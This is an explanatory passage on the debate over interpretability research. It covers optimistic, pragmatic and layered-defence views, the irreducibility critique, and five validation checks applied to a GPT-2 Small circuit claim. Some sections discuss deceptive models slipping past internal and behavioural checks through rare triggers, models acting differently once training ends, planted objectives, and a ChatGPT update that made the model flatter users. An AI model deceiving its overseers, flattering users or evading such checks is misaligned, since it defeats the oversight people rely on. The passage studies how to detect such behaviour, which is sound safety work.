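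Eric Ho makes a broader case for optimism in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because researchers can measure everything and repeat any experiment. He also estimates that the field has fewer than 150 full-time researchers, so a lot remains untried. To illustrate what better tools could do, he cites an April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off before the release, but they couldn't trace that impression to a change inside the model. Ho runs a company that sells interpretability, but he acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can eventually explain.

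Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind take a pragmatic approach. They think interpretability can be very useful without full understanding, and they choose tasks on today's models that resemble problems expected in future ones. They will use any method that works, including methods that don't involve examining the model's internals. The auditing exercise and the study of test awareness fit this approach. Researchers who work this way find out quickly when a tool is no better than a prompt, but their success depends on how closely the tasks they choose resemble future problems. A method that finds planted objectives in current models might miss one that a more capable model was trying to hide.

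Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as one layer of protection among several. Suppose a behavioural test would catch half of all deceptive models, whether or not the internal search had caught them. Of the 76 deceptive models that passed the search, 38 would also pass the test. A model that passed both would have about a 4% chance of being deceptive, compared with 7.8% after the search alone and 5.3% after the behavioural test alone.

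Combining two checks for deception works only if they fail for different reasons. If models deceive only after a rare trigger, and both checks use ordinary text without that trigger, they may miss the same models. A clean result from the second check would then add little evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend combining safeguards that work in different ways and testing them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. They also warn that interpretability uses money and people that might reduce risk more elsewhere, for example in safety training or tests of behaviour.

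Some critics think the effort to understand the internals of neural networks is misdirected. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues that advanced AI will probably be computationally irreducible, which means that nothing can predict what it will do faster than running it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists have no such formula for how a forest will change. The essay compares the attempt to understand large models circuit by circuit with the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from its neurons upwards, which it describes as a failure. It recommends simple safety plans that don't depend on detailed knowledge of an AI's internals, such as limiting what the AI is able to do.

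One commenter on the essay accepts that nobody could predict an advanced AI's every action, but denies that safety requires it. AlphaZero is a program that plays chess far better than any person. Someone who knows roughly how it works cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is still in training and behaves differently once training ends, without being able to predict what it will say. The essayist agrees that such coarse predictions may be possible but remains somewhat pessimistic about them.

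Later evidence supports the reply in small cases. Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to predict that their model would fail on long lists, and it did. Irreducibility would rule out this kind of shortcut, although the model was tiny and the task simple. For large models, the argument is still a reason to expect general predictions about particular behaviours rather than a complete forecast.

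### Five checks on one claim

Whichever position is right, researchers need to state what a particular explanation has established. Barez and colleagues propose five checks and recommend reporting the results of all five along with any failures. We can try them on the well-studied claim that GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object with a circuit of 26 attention heads.

The **attribution faithfulness** check compares the importance a method assigns to each part with the measured effect of changing that part. The two should be correlated and similar in size. If a method gives three heads scores of 1, 2 and 3 and their true effects are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but the scores are too low by an average of 2. The claim that the circuit's name mover heads are important passes this check if "importance" means their direct contribution, but not if it means what the model loses without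 them, because the backup heads compensate.

**Completeness.** The circuit's score of 87% is an average, and on some sentences the circuit differs greatly from the model. The score also depends on the layers of neurons, which Wang and colleagues left in place, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues also suggest reporting the share of inputs on which removing the circuit has a meaningful effect, which requires choosing how large an effect counts as meaningful.

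**Stability.** A result should survive changes that ought not to matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase. For paraphrases, Barez and colleagues use

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect) / (average squared effect)

If ablating a part has an effect of 2 on every paraphrase, the score is 1. If the effect is 3 on one paraphrase and 1 on another, the score is 0.8, and effects of 2 and −2 give 0. In a related test, the circuit's 87% changes so much with the method of ablation that any report of the figure has to state the procedure used.

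**Causal validity** covers specificity as well as necessity and sufficiency. Specificity is the target behaviour's share of all the effects that researchers measure when they remove a part. If removing some heads changes the target score by 3 and two control tasks by 0.5 each, specificity is 3/4, or 75%. With ten such control tasks, the same heads would score 3/8, or about 38%, so a score means little without the list of controls. Interventions show that the circuit's heads affect the choice of name, but also that parts outside the circuit matter. The circuit's specificity is also doubtful, because its induction heads normally have other uses and removing them would probably affect other tasks.

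The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict that an extra mention of "Mary" would confuse the model. This is encouraging, but measuring how useful the explanation is would require comparing people who know about the circuit with people who do not.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only possible ones, that any pass mark is partly arbitrary, and that running all five checks on a large model could cost too much. Even so, the checks show which words in the original claim go beyond the evidence. "Identifies the indirect object" suggests an ability that covers all such sentences, and "with a circuit of 26 attention heads" suggests that nothing else is needed. A version that says only what the researchers tested would be:

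GPT-2 Small kept 87% of the average gap between its scores for the right and wrong names when the outputs of all but 26 of its 144 attention heads were replaced with averages from similar sentences. The test used sentences built from 15 templates and left the model's layers of neurons in place.
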